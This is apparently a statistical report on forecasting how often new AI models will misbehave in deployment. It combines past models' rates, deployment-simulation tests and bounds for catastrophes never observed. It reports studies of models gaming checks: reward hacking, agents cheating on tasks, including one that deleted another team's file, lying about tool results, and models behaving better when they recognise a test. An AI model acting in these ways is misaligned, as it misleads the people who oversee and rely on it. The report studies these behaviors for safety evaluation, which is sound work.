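Extrapolation has a better record for safety probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), from Anthropic, tested them on 20 models from five families and found that the lowest achievable error fell as a power of model size. Laws fitted to a family's smallest models predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases. The researchers could vary the size of the model and the number of training examples while keeping the task the same. But a developer's successive products differ in much more than size, and their real-world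 misbehavior also depends on what users ask.

### A training method without precedent

Suppose the developer used a new method to train the next model. We can add a covariate z, equal to 1 for models trained with that method and 0 for the rest, with coefficient γ. But z is 0 for every model in the record, so the posterior for γ is the same as its prior. Regression software often drops the column for z, which amounts to assuming that the new method has no effect. A flat prior on γ would instead make the forecast infinitely wide.

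The forecaster has to choose a distribution for γ using her own judgment. If she thinks a new method typically changes the rate by a factor of 2 in either direction, γ has a standard deviation of 0.69, and the forecast's variance increases by 0.69². If she also treats the pooled spread of 0.43 from OpenAI's record as exact, the 95% range for the next model widens from a factor of 2.6 each way, based on the record alone, to a factor of 5.3, which depends mostly on her judgment about γ.

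She can replace part of that judgment with data if the developer has changed its methods several times before. She can then treat the methods' effects as draws from a common distribution, and their scatter indicates the likely size of a new method's effect but not its direction. To predict the direction, she needs a reason specific to the method or tests of the new model itself.

Such effects can be large. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers finetuned models on examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the task. The examples involved only minor harm, but successful reward hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent, a ninefold increase in the odds with no change in model size. Developers do not normally train their products to cheat, so this is closer to an upper limit than a typical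 effect. The increase was greater for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so a coefficient measured on small models may be wrong for large ones.

When only one past model has used the method, the regression can estimate γ but cannot separate the method's effect from that model's other peculiarities. Without further covariates, the forecast for the next model trained the same way is that one model's rate, with a variance of 2τᵣ². Similarly, if the developer introduced a method and a large increase in scale at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the rates alone how much each contributed to the change.

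### Models within families within developers

Many known differences are groupings rather than quantities. Models belong to families, and families belong to developers. A multilevel model gives each level its own variation:

θ = μ + developer effect + family effect + model effect

Each effect comes from a distribution centered on zero, with standard deviations σ_d, σ_f and σ_m. If we knew the group effects and the spreads exactly, the variance of the forecast would depend only on what is new:

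- another model in a known family: σ_m²
- a new family from a known developer: σ_f² + σ_m²
- a model from an unknown developer: σ_d² + σ_f² + σ_m²

In practice we also have to add the uncertainty about the known effects and the spreads. To estimate σ_f, a developer with only one family in its record needs other developers' records or a prior.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute provide a framework and software for such models in *HiBayES*. They mostly apply it to test results, where repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and they list model families and developers as further sources of variation. The framework estimates all the levels together and shrinks each group's estimate toward the average of similar groups. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data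 points. They warn that analyses that ignore these levels lead to overconfident conclusions, which often fail on new data.

The framework uses a binomial distribution for the counts and a linear model for the log odds, so it can handle rates near zero or one. The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary, *HiBayES*, describes a test on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. Models solved some of these tasks every time and others never, and a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the chance of success vary, fitted the results better than a plain binomial. The worked examples estimate the abilities of models already tested. To forecast an untested model, a user would have to draw new effects from the fitted distributions.

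Results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, show why the levels matter. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The table shows the published figures for three developers with more than one model.

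| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Highest-scoring Gemini 4 model | 19.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

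We split the variation in these nine figures into two levels, using log odds because some rates are far from zero. The standard deviation is about 1.6 between developers and 1.0 between models from the same developer. If we took those numbers as exact, 95 percent of a known developer's models would have odds of cheating within a factor of 7 of that developer's typical odds. A model from an unknown developer would have a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of 38 of the overall average.

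Knowing the developer helps a great deal but still leaves a wide range. The estimates are also fragile. Three developers are too few to estimate σ_d well, and leaving out Gemini 3.8 Flash alone would lower the spread within developers from 1.0 to 0.6. News coverage favors extreme results, and we have figures for fewer than half of the models. Some of the variation is also sampling error, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

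Differences between models from the same developer also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on a different cheating benchmark. A multilevel model can include an effect for each combination of AI model and test, but estimating these effects requires results for the same AI models on several tests.

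### Whether the order of release matters

A random walk is the main alternative to exchangeable rates for models released in sequence:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + eₜ, with eₜ ~ N(0, ω²)

Each model's rate differs from its predecessor's by a random step. The best forecast for the next model is therefore the latest model's rate, which is the previous-rate baseline. Older rates don't affect the center of the forecast, but they still help estimate the size of the steps, ω.

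The random walk makes sense if developers build each model by modifying the last one, so that changes accumulate. Exchangeable rates make more sense if developers retrain the relevant behavior each time and aim for the same standard. If rates are exchangeable, the forecast for the model five releases ahead is the same as for the next one, but in a random walk the standard deviation of the forecast is √5 times as large for the later model.

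We can use OpenAI's first three models to check for a random walk, in which models two steps apart should differ by √2 times as much, on the logarithmic scale, as neighbors do. Across the eight categories, neighboring models typically differed by a factor of 1.84, so a random walk implies a factor of about 2.4 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The actual factor was 1.81, as we would expect if release order made no difference.

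GPT-5.4's rates support the opposite conclusion. The table shows the factor by which each forecast missed those rates, using the geometric mean (the average on the log scale) for the three earlier models.

| Category | Miss using GPT-5.2's rate | Miss using the three-model average |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Harassment | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Hate | 2.19 | 1.97 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.57 | 1.63 |
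| Violence (graphic depictions) | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 1.16 | 1.87 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 1.35 | 1.45 |

The previous rate was closer than the average of three in seven of the eight categories. If rates are exchangeable and normally distributed on the log scale, the previous rate should be closer in about 39 percent of cases, and in a random walk it should be closer in about 61 percent. If the categories were independent, seven out of eight would be 15 times as likely under the random walk as under exchangeability. But all eight results come from one release. If the categories were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result, which is only 1.6 times as likely under the random walk. The strength of the evidence lies between those figures, and we cannot tell where from so few releases.

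The result was not as clear for the previous release. When we forecast GPT-5.2's rates from those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the latest rate was more accurate in four categories and the average was more accurate in four others. The result for GPT-5.4 could also be due to traffic. Of the three earlier samples, GPT-5.2's was the closest in time to GPT-5.4's, so users' requests may have been more alike in those two samples. That would make the rates closer even if the models' own tendencies were exchangeable.

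For the next release, the choice between a random walk and exchangeable rates often makes only a modest difference. With steps pooled across categories, the random walk would have given a 95% range of about 5 to 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4's hate rate, compared with 7 to 56 for exchangeable rates with the same pooling. The choice matters more when the latest rate is unusual. For non-violent wrongdoing, the central forecast would have been 13.2 with the random walk and 21.3 with the average.

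A trend is a stronger assumption than a random walk, because it predicts the direction of the next step. Fitting a separate straight line in release order to each of the eight categories leaves a pooled residual spread of 0.43, the same as without the lines. For hate alone, the line predicts 30.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, reasonably close to the actual 39.0, but its 95% interval extends by a factor of more than 100 million in each direction.

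Even a forecast based on a much longer record can be wrong. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared rule-breaking in 44 model versions, all tested at about the same time. Among the 28 released before July 2026, the odds of cheating rose by a factor of 2.83 with each later year of release. Extending that trend by six months would have predicted a further 68 percent rise in the odds. Instead, cheating was much rarer among the versions released from July onward. The researchers chose July as the dividing point after seeing the data, so the exact pattern needs to be tested on later models. They also note that release date is correlated with capability, training and developers' decisions, so the decline does not show that newer training practices reduced cheating.

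The direction of change also differs between product families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. In several families the newer models did less harm, but those in the Grok and GPT families did worse than their predecessors.

### Giving older models less weight

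Forecasters who suspect that old models have become less relevant can discount them instead of dropping them. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data, D₀, to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(θ | D₀) ∝ L(θ; D₀)ᵃ × π(θ)

Here L is the likelihood and π is the prior before any data. With a = 1 the old data count fully, and with a = 0 they are ignored. For event counts, the parameter a works like a similarity weight in launch regulation, so it also does not account for real differences between models.

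We can work out the power that would make up for those differences. Suppose we forecast from a single old model with n events, and the models' true log rates are exchangeable with spread τ. The forecast's variance should be 1/n + 2τ², since both the old model and the new one vary around the average. The power prior gives 1/(an). Setting the two equal gives

a = 1 / (1 + 2nτ²)

With the pooled spread of 0.43, the power a should be about 0.07 for GPT-5.2's 36 hate events and 0.01 for GPT-5.4's 273. A power of 0.5 would be too high for GPT-5.4, because it would leave the equivalent of 136 events and a 95% range of only about 18 percent each way. The right power depends on the sample size, so a developer cannot apply one value to every old model.

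Time-decayed weights work better when applied to the models' log rates than to their event counts. One rule gives each model half the weight of the next newer one, so the latest three get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The next table compares this rule with the other two forecasts. The middle columns give the variance of the forecast error, ignoring sampling error, and the last column gives the typical miss for GPT-5.4 across the eight categories (the root-mean-square error in log rates, converted to a factor).

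| Forecast | Error variance if rates are exchangeable | Error variance in a random walk | Typical miss for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models | 1.33 τ² | 1.56 ω² | 1.70 |
| Latest model only | 2.00 τ² | 1.00 ω² | 1.50 |
| Weights halved with each release | 1.43 τ² | 1.20 ω² | 1.54 |

The halving rule is never the most accurate of the three forecasts, but its error variance is only 7 percent above the lowest value if rates are exchangeable and 20 percent above it if they follow a random walk. Choosing the wrong one of the other two forecasts raises the variance by at least 50 percent. Halving the weights is therefore a reasonable default for a developer that cannot tell which pattern the rates follow.

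Declining weights also have a theoretical basis if the underlying tendency follows a random walk and temporary conditions add an error to each measured log rate. When these errors are as large as a typical step of the walk, the best weights for the latest three models in a long record are 62, 24 and 9 percent. Smaller errors would shift more weight to the latest model.

The same question arises within a single deployment, where a developer can use a long stretch of conversations or only the last few weeks. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from a long period, partly to guard against seasonal changes, but their later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic might have predicted better. However, a shorter window contains fewer events. At GPT-5.2's rate of hateful replies, a sample of 50,000 replies would contain about nine, with a relative error of a third. For rare misbehavior,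 the gain in relevance may therefore not make up for the loss of data.

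## Adding the new model's own pre-release tests

Once a new model exists, its developer can test it and use the results to update the forecast made from earlier models, which serves as the prior. Drug researchers combine old and new evidence in the same way, but a new drug trial directly measures the quantity they want to know. A pre-release test measures an AI model's behavior under test conditions, which may differ from real use. The calculations from OpenAI's published rates in this section are ours.

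### The forecast as a prior

Many drug trials compare patients who get a new treatment with a control group. If earlier trials had similar control groups, researchers can reuse the results from those groups and recruit fewer new control patients. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010) describes how to do this with a random-effects model. The model's predictive distribution for the new trial's control group becomes that group's prior, which is called a meta-analytic-predictive prior.

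A prior built from earlier trials carries far less information than the same number of new patients would. In one example, 930 control patients from 11 trials provided as much information as about 90 new patients. In another, where the trials differed more, 363 patients from four trials were equivalent to about 20. The equivalent number of new patients can't exceed the variance within trials divided by the variance between them, however many old patients there are.

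For misbehavior rates, that limit is 1/τ² events, or 5.5 events with the pooled spread of 0.43. Only three models preceded GPT-5.4, so the forecast of its hate rate is below the limit. Their roughly 135 hateful replies give about as much information about GPT-5.4's rate as four of its own would, if we could observe them in real use.

### Why a test needs its own error term

Before release, developers can observe the model only in tests. We can write a test result as

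y_test = θ_new + b + e

where y_test is the log rate in the test, θ_new is the true log rate in real use, b is the bias of the test, and e is sampling error. Running more test prompts reduces e but does nothing to b.

A developer could measure a constant bias on earlier models and correct for it, but the bias changes from model to model. OpenAI tested its models on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5 wrote hateful content in response to 11.7 percent of them, about 1,030 times its rate in real use. GPT-5.2 did so for 2.1 percent, about 120 times its rate in real use. If a developer had divided GPT-5.2's test result by GPT-5's ratio, it would have forecast 2 hateful replies per 100,000 instead of the actual 17.8.

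Tests can be biased for several reasons. Developers may train a new model on the kinds of prompts that defeated the old one, so it improves more on those prompts than on others. The model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. The test software may also lack tools, such as web search, that the model has in real use.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, addresses a similar problem in its draft guidance on Bayesian trials. It says a model can include an explicit bias parameter if there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias, or reason to suspect one. For AI, that evidence has to come from earlier models with both a test result and a measured rate in real use. OpenAI has published both for several models.

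### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation aims to reduce the bias by making the test resemble real use. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation through that message and have the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each misbehavior is the share of replies that the grader labels as that misbehavior. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because generating several did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

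The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models and tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine included lying about tool results, inventing facts and remarking that a conversation looks like a test. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in real use.

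Across the 60 forecasts for the three newer models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale. But any method that can tell common from rare misbehavior will produce a high correlation, because the rates differ so widely. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts more than 100 times as often as it remarked on being tested. Predicting how each rate will change from one model to the next is harder.

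### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues checked whether each method predicted the direction of change in the nine categories that the difficult prompts also cover. Among the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 percent) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54 percent).

Extremism accounts for much of this gap. Every extremism score on the difficult prompts was zero, so the study counted those prompts as wrong on extremism for all three releases. Without extremism, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts for 7 of 10. With small changes included as well, the simulation was right for 17 of 24 and the difficult prompts for 16.

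The simulation therefore has an advantage only for large changes, and ten cases from three releases are too few to measure that advantage well. The cases are not independent either, since several categories can rise or fall together when a model changes. But large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simulation did not need a separate set of prompts for each kind of misbehavior.

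### The contest with the previous rate

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous-rate baseline. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the result did not support the hypothesis.

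A few common misbehaviors largely determined the average score. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, while the simulation had forecast 127 and the baseline 268. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average than the baseline.

The simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This split partly follows from how the researchers defined the groups, because the baseline is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group and by less in the second. Developers also can't use the split to choose a method, because they don't know before release which rates will change.

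We calculated the typical miss for each release as before, using the same eight categories. The last column shows a third method, which multiplies the previous model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the previous model's simulated rate. If the simulated rates are always too low by the same factor, this method cancels the error.

| Model forecast | Previous rate | Simulation | Previous rate × simulated change |
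|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| All three | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

No method is clearly best overall. The simulation did well for GPT-5.1, when several rates changed sharply. It did badly for GPT-5.2, predicting about a quarter of the actual rates of unsafe help with self-harm and help with violent wrongdoing. The third method was the most accurate for GPT-5.4, but one release is weak evidence for preferring it.

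### How the forecasts changed after registration

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules publicly, so readers can see what they changed later. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed their final GPT-5.4 forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

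After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. It had also made an error in the forecasts based on difficult prompts. Correcting them improved the results of both methods the simulation was compared with.

| Version | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against difficult prompts |
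|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either competitor.

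### Where the errors came from

A simulation can mispredict the rate of unwanted behavior because users' requests change after the release or because the replay differs from real use. To separate these causes, the researchers used GPT-5.4's simulated replies to conversations from the period when it was in use. Any difference between the simulated and real rates comes from the replay environment.

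The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product's software, and says it has since fixed this. If so, future errors may be smaller, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that.

Tools pose a more fundamental difficulty, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and developers can't safely let an untested model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a third model to try to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated ones. When the simulating model had little information, the third model mistook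 the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network connections, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The replay largely avoided the problem of models recognizing tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to judge whether conversations were tests, said yes for 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests. Yet the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.2 were the least accurate of the three sets, so a replay that looks real to the model can still give the wrong rates.

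Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's conversations. In 63.9 percent of cases, the WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

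### Combining the record and the simulation

To combine the record with the simulation, we need an error size for each. For hate, the record of the first three models gives a forecast centered at 19.8 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 0.49 on the log scale. This standard deviation is the pooled spread of 0.43, which we treat as exact here, times √(1 + 1/3).

The simulation predicted 25.1. To estimate its error, we compared its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the actual rates in the eight categories. The 16 errors have a root mean square of 0.68 on the log scale, a factor of about 2. They include both bias and sampling error, so we don't need to estimate the two separately.

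If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, we weight each log rate by one divided by its error variance:

- record: log rate 2.98, weight 1/0.49² ≈ 4.1
- simulation: log rate 3.22, weight 1/0.68² ≈ 2.2

The weighted average is 3.07, or about 21 per 100,000. The standard deviation is 1/√(4.1 + 2.2), or 0.40, which gives a 95% range of about 10 to 47. GPT-5.4's actual rate of 39.0 was inside the range but well above its center. Under the forecast, the probability of a rate at least that high was about 7 percent.

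| Evidence used | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance of a rate above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 19.8 | 7.5 to 52 | 3% |
| Simulation alone | 25.1 | 6.6 to 95 | 16% |
| Both, with independent errors | 21 | 10 to 47 | 2% |
| Both, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 21 | 8 to 53 | 3% |
| Both, with only sampling error for the simulation | 25 | 19 to 32 | about 1 in 10 million |

The last row shows the forecast if a developer treats the simulation as real use. A simulated rate of 25.1 per 100,000 means about 50 hateful replies in a sample of 200,000, so the sampling error is only 14 percent and the simulation gets far more weight than the record of earlier models. The resulting range is narrow, but the actual rate was far outside it.

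The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. Both forecasts rely on how people used earlier models, so a change in users' requests can bias both in the same direction. For GPT-5.4, the simulation and the three-model average missed in the same direction in seven of the eight categories, and in the eighth the simulation was exactly right. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.3 for GPT-5.2. With the error sizes we used, the simulation would add no information once the correlation reached about 0.72.

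The error size of 0.68 is also uncertain because it comes from only two releases, with errors of 0.43 for GPT-5.1 and 0.86 for GPT-5.2. Using the larger figure instead of the smaller one widens the combined range only from 12–43 to 9–48, because the record limits the range in both cases.

The simulation also tended to underestimate rates, by an average of 23 percent for GPT-5.1 and 37 percent for GPT-5.2. Correcting for the average shortfall raises the simulated hate rate to 36 and the combined forecast to about 25, with a range of 12 to 53. The corrected forecast is closer to the actual rate, and the simulation again underestimated rates for GPT-5.4, by 15 percent on average. But two releases were weak evidence for the correction when GPT-5.4 came out, and if OpenAI has fixed the cause, the same correction would make future forecasts too high.

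We applied the uncorrected method to all eight categories. GPT-5.4's rates all fell inside the 95% ranges, and the central forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.56. That is better than using the average of the three earlier models as the forecast (1.70), but slightly worse than using GPT-5.2's rates (1.50) or the simulation alone (1.40). The combined forecast gave the simulation only about a third of the weight because the simulation had forecast GPT-5.2's rates poorly. Giving it more weight would have improved the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

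### When the tests contradict the record

Suppose the simulation had predicted 200 hateful replies per 100,000, ten times the record's central forecast. The weighted average would be 44, with a range of 20 to 96. Neither source supports that average, and the ratio between the top and bottom of the range would be the same as when the two sources agreed. A better method would account for the possibility that the record doesn't apply to this model, perhaps because the developer changed its training.

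Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, examine a solution that Schmidli and colleagues proposed for drug trials in 2014. The robust mixture prior combines the forecast from old data with a much wider, vague distribution:

prior = w × forecast from the record + (1 − w) × vague distribution

The FDA guidance interprets the weight w as the probability that the old data apply. The new data then change the weight:

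new odds for the record = w/(1 − w) × (probability of the test result under the record's forecast) / (probability of the test result under the vague distribution)

The record gains weight if the test result is close to what the record predicts, but most of the weight shifts to the vague distribution if the result is far away. The power prior instead discounts old data by the same amount regardless of the new data.

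In our example, we set w to 0.8 and centered the vague distribution at 19.8 with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. That standard deviation makes the distribution about as informative as a single event, and Weru and colleagues describe a vague distribution worth one observation as the current recommendation. The table shows the central forecast and 95% range for three possible simulation results, with the simulation's error held at 0.68.

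| Simulated rate | Record's weight after the test | Forecast without the vague part | Forecast with the vague part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 (actual) | 85% | 21 (10 to 47) | 22 (9 to 51) |
| 100 | 69% | 34 (16 to 75) | 39 (16 to 132) |
| 200 | 45% | 44 (20 to 96) | 64 (23 to 249) |

The vague part makes almost no difference when the sources agree. When they disagree, it widens the range, mostly upward. At a simulated rate of 200, the record still has 45 percent of the weight, because the simulation has often been wrong by a factor of 2 and one result isn't enough to discount the record completely. A more precise test would shift the weight faster.

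Making the vague distribution extremely wide makes the forecast less cautious, because the earlier record then keeps more weight when new results contradict it. With a standard deviation of 100, the distribution spreads so much of its probability over absurd rates that it gives hardly any to a rate of 200. The record would then keep 91 percent of the weight after that result. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, simulated a trial with an almost infinitely wide vague distribution and found that the old data kept all the weight no matter how strongly the new data contradicted them.

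Ratta and colleagues argue that a very wide distribution can still work if researchers choose its width and the weight w together. In our example, lowering w from 80 to 4.6 percent would compensate for a standard deviation of 100. The record would again have 85 percent of the weight after a simulated rate of 25.1, but only 11 percent after a rate of 200. This can make sense in a drug trial, where researchers mainly use the result after the new data arrive. It suits an AI developer less well, because the developer also uses the prior as its forecast before testing, and a prior with 95 percent of its weight on absurd rates is useless for that. In addition, w would no longer be the probability that the record applies.

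Weru and colleagues recommend other ways to handle strong conflicts, such as using a t distribution, which has heavier tails, as the vague distribution. If the vague distribution is a normal distribution centered on the old data, as in our example, it still pulls the estimate toward the old rate, and the error can grow without limit as the conflict grows. Heavier tails bound this error. Weru and colleagues also warn that the combined distribution can have two peaks, one near the old data and one near the new. A developer that finds two peaks should investigate why the sources disagree, because a single central forecast could fall between the peaks, at a rate that is unlikely according to both sources.

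### Forecasts from the training data

A developer may be able to forecast some changes before it trains the model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study training data that look harmless but give a model unexpected preferences, such as number sequences that make it favor pandas. Before training the model, they run it on the data, average its internal activity, and add that average to its activity while it answers test questions. The answers serve as a forecast of its behavior after training. On one model this took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the training.

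The results for that model, Qwen3-14B, varied widely:

| Behavior | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda as its favorite animal | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Names Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Names New York City as its favorite place | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe answers, after training on harmless instructions | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |

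The forecast for pandas was close, the one for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. A developer forecasting a new model would not have that advantage.

A forecast from training data could be added to the combination as a third source with its own error term. It could be most useful when a developer changes its training method, because the record can't show whether the new method will raise or lower the rates. But the developer would first have to make such forecasts for several released models and compare them with the rates in real use. If the misses were as large as those for Reagan and New York, the error term would be so large that the forecast would hardly change the result.

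## Harms with no past cases

Every forecast so far has started from misbehavior that earlier models had shown at least a few times. The harms that worry developers most, such as a model helping someone carry out a deadly attack, may have no past cases. If no cases have been recorded, we can still put an upper limit on how often the earlier models caused such a harm, but that limit applies to the next model only under assumptions that we cannot test with the record. The calculations in this section are ours unless we name a source.

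### Zero events in one model

Suppose people have used a model N times without a catastrophe. If each use has probability p of causing one, the probability of no catastrophes in N uses is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. If p were above 3/N, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been more than 95 percent, so 3/N is an upper 95% limit on p.

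Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. For example, if none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. It could also be far lower, because the rule gives only an upper limit.

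If a deployment simulation of 1 million conversations contained no catastrophe, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate would be about 3 per million, or up to 3,000 catastrophes in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of this size would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The simulation would have about a 10 percent chance of containing such a failure, while a billion real conversations would contain about 100.

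The rule of three also assumes that someone notices every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a developer's monitoring catches only one catastrophe in five, the limit rises from 3/N to 15/N. An attack planned with a chatbot's help might come months after the conversation, and investigators might never learn of the chatbot's role.

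### Ten models without a catastrophe

Suppose that ten earlier models each had a billion uses and none caused a catastrophe. Taken alone, each model's record gives an upper limit of 3 catastrophes per billion uses. If all models share one true rate, we can pool the ten billion uses, and the limit falls to 3 per ten billion for every model, including the eleventh.

But perhaps each model either has a dangerous flaw or doesn't, depending on how its training turned out. If a billion uses are enough to reveal the flaw, the record consists of ten models without it, and further use of those models adds no evidence about the next one. Laplace's rule adds one flawed and one sound model to the record, which gives a 1/12 chance that the next model has the flaw. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each, which gives 0.5/11, or 1/22.

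These figures are compatible with a limit of 3 in ten billion because the limit is a rate per use, while 1 in 12 is a probability for a whole model. The table compares the two assumptions, using a flat prior in both columns. It assumes that a flawed model causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 uses.

| | All models share one rate | Each model has the flaw or doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe in the next model's first million uses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
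| Chance of a catastrophe in its first billion uses | 1 in 11 | 1 in 12 |
| Expected catastrophes in a billion uses, if there is at least one | 1.1 | 10,000 |

Over a billion uses, the two assumptions give almost the same chance of at least one catastrophe. They differ in how soon the first would come and how many more would follow if nobody withdrew the model. A limited first release is therefore much more useful if models differ in their rates. If they share one rate, the first million uses will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, and the developer will learn very little from them.

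Both results also depend on the zero counts being correct. If one of the ten models had caused a catastrophe that nobody traced back to it, the limit for a shared rate would rise from 3.0 to 4.7 in ten billion, and Laplace's rule would give the next model a 1 in 6 chance of having the flaw. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes a similar check for meta-analyses, which adds up to three imaginary cases to each study that recorded none and repeats the analysis to see whether the conclusion changes.

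### Why the zeros cannot settle the question

The random-effects model covers both possibilities. If τ, the between-model spread, is zero, all AI models share one rate. If τ is very large, most have negligible rates and a few have high ones. Each row of the table pairs a value of τ with the median rate that gives a 50 percent chance of ten clean records, each covering a billion uses.

| Spread between models (τ) | Median rate per trillion uses | Chance that the next model's rate exceeds 1 in 100 million | Chance that it exceeds 1 in a million |
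|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 2.2% | 0.3% |

The record is equally probable in all three rows, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. We could add a row for any τ, because a lower median always makes up for a larger spread. For hate, we could tell that τ was not zero because the three earlier models' counts differed. Here all ten counts are zero, which could happen even if one model's true rate were a thousand times another's.

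The forecast therefore depends on the prior for τ, and for catastrophes we have no similar past records to build one from. The pooled spread of 0.43 describes common misbehavior such as harassment and sexual content. Using it here would assume that catastrophic flaws vary just as little from model to model.

A forecaster who can't decide between the assumptions can weight them by how plausible she finds them. Suppose that after seeing the record, she gives 90 percent to a shared rate and 10 percent to the possibility that each model either has the flaw or doesn't. Her estimated chance of a catastrophe in the first million uses is then about 0.8 percent, or 1 in 120, and almost all of it comes from the second assumption.

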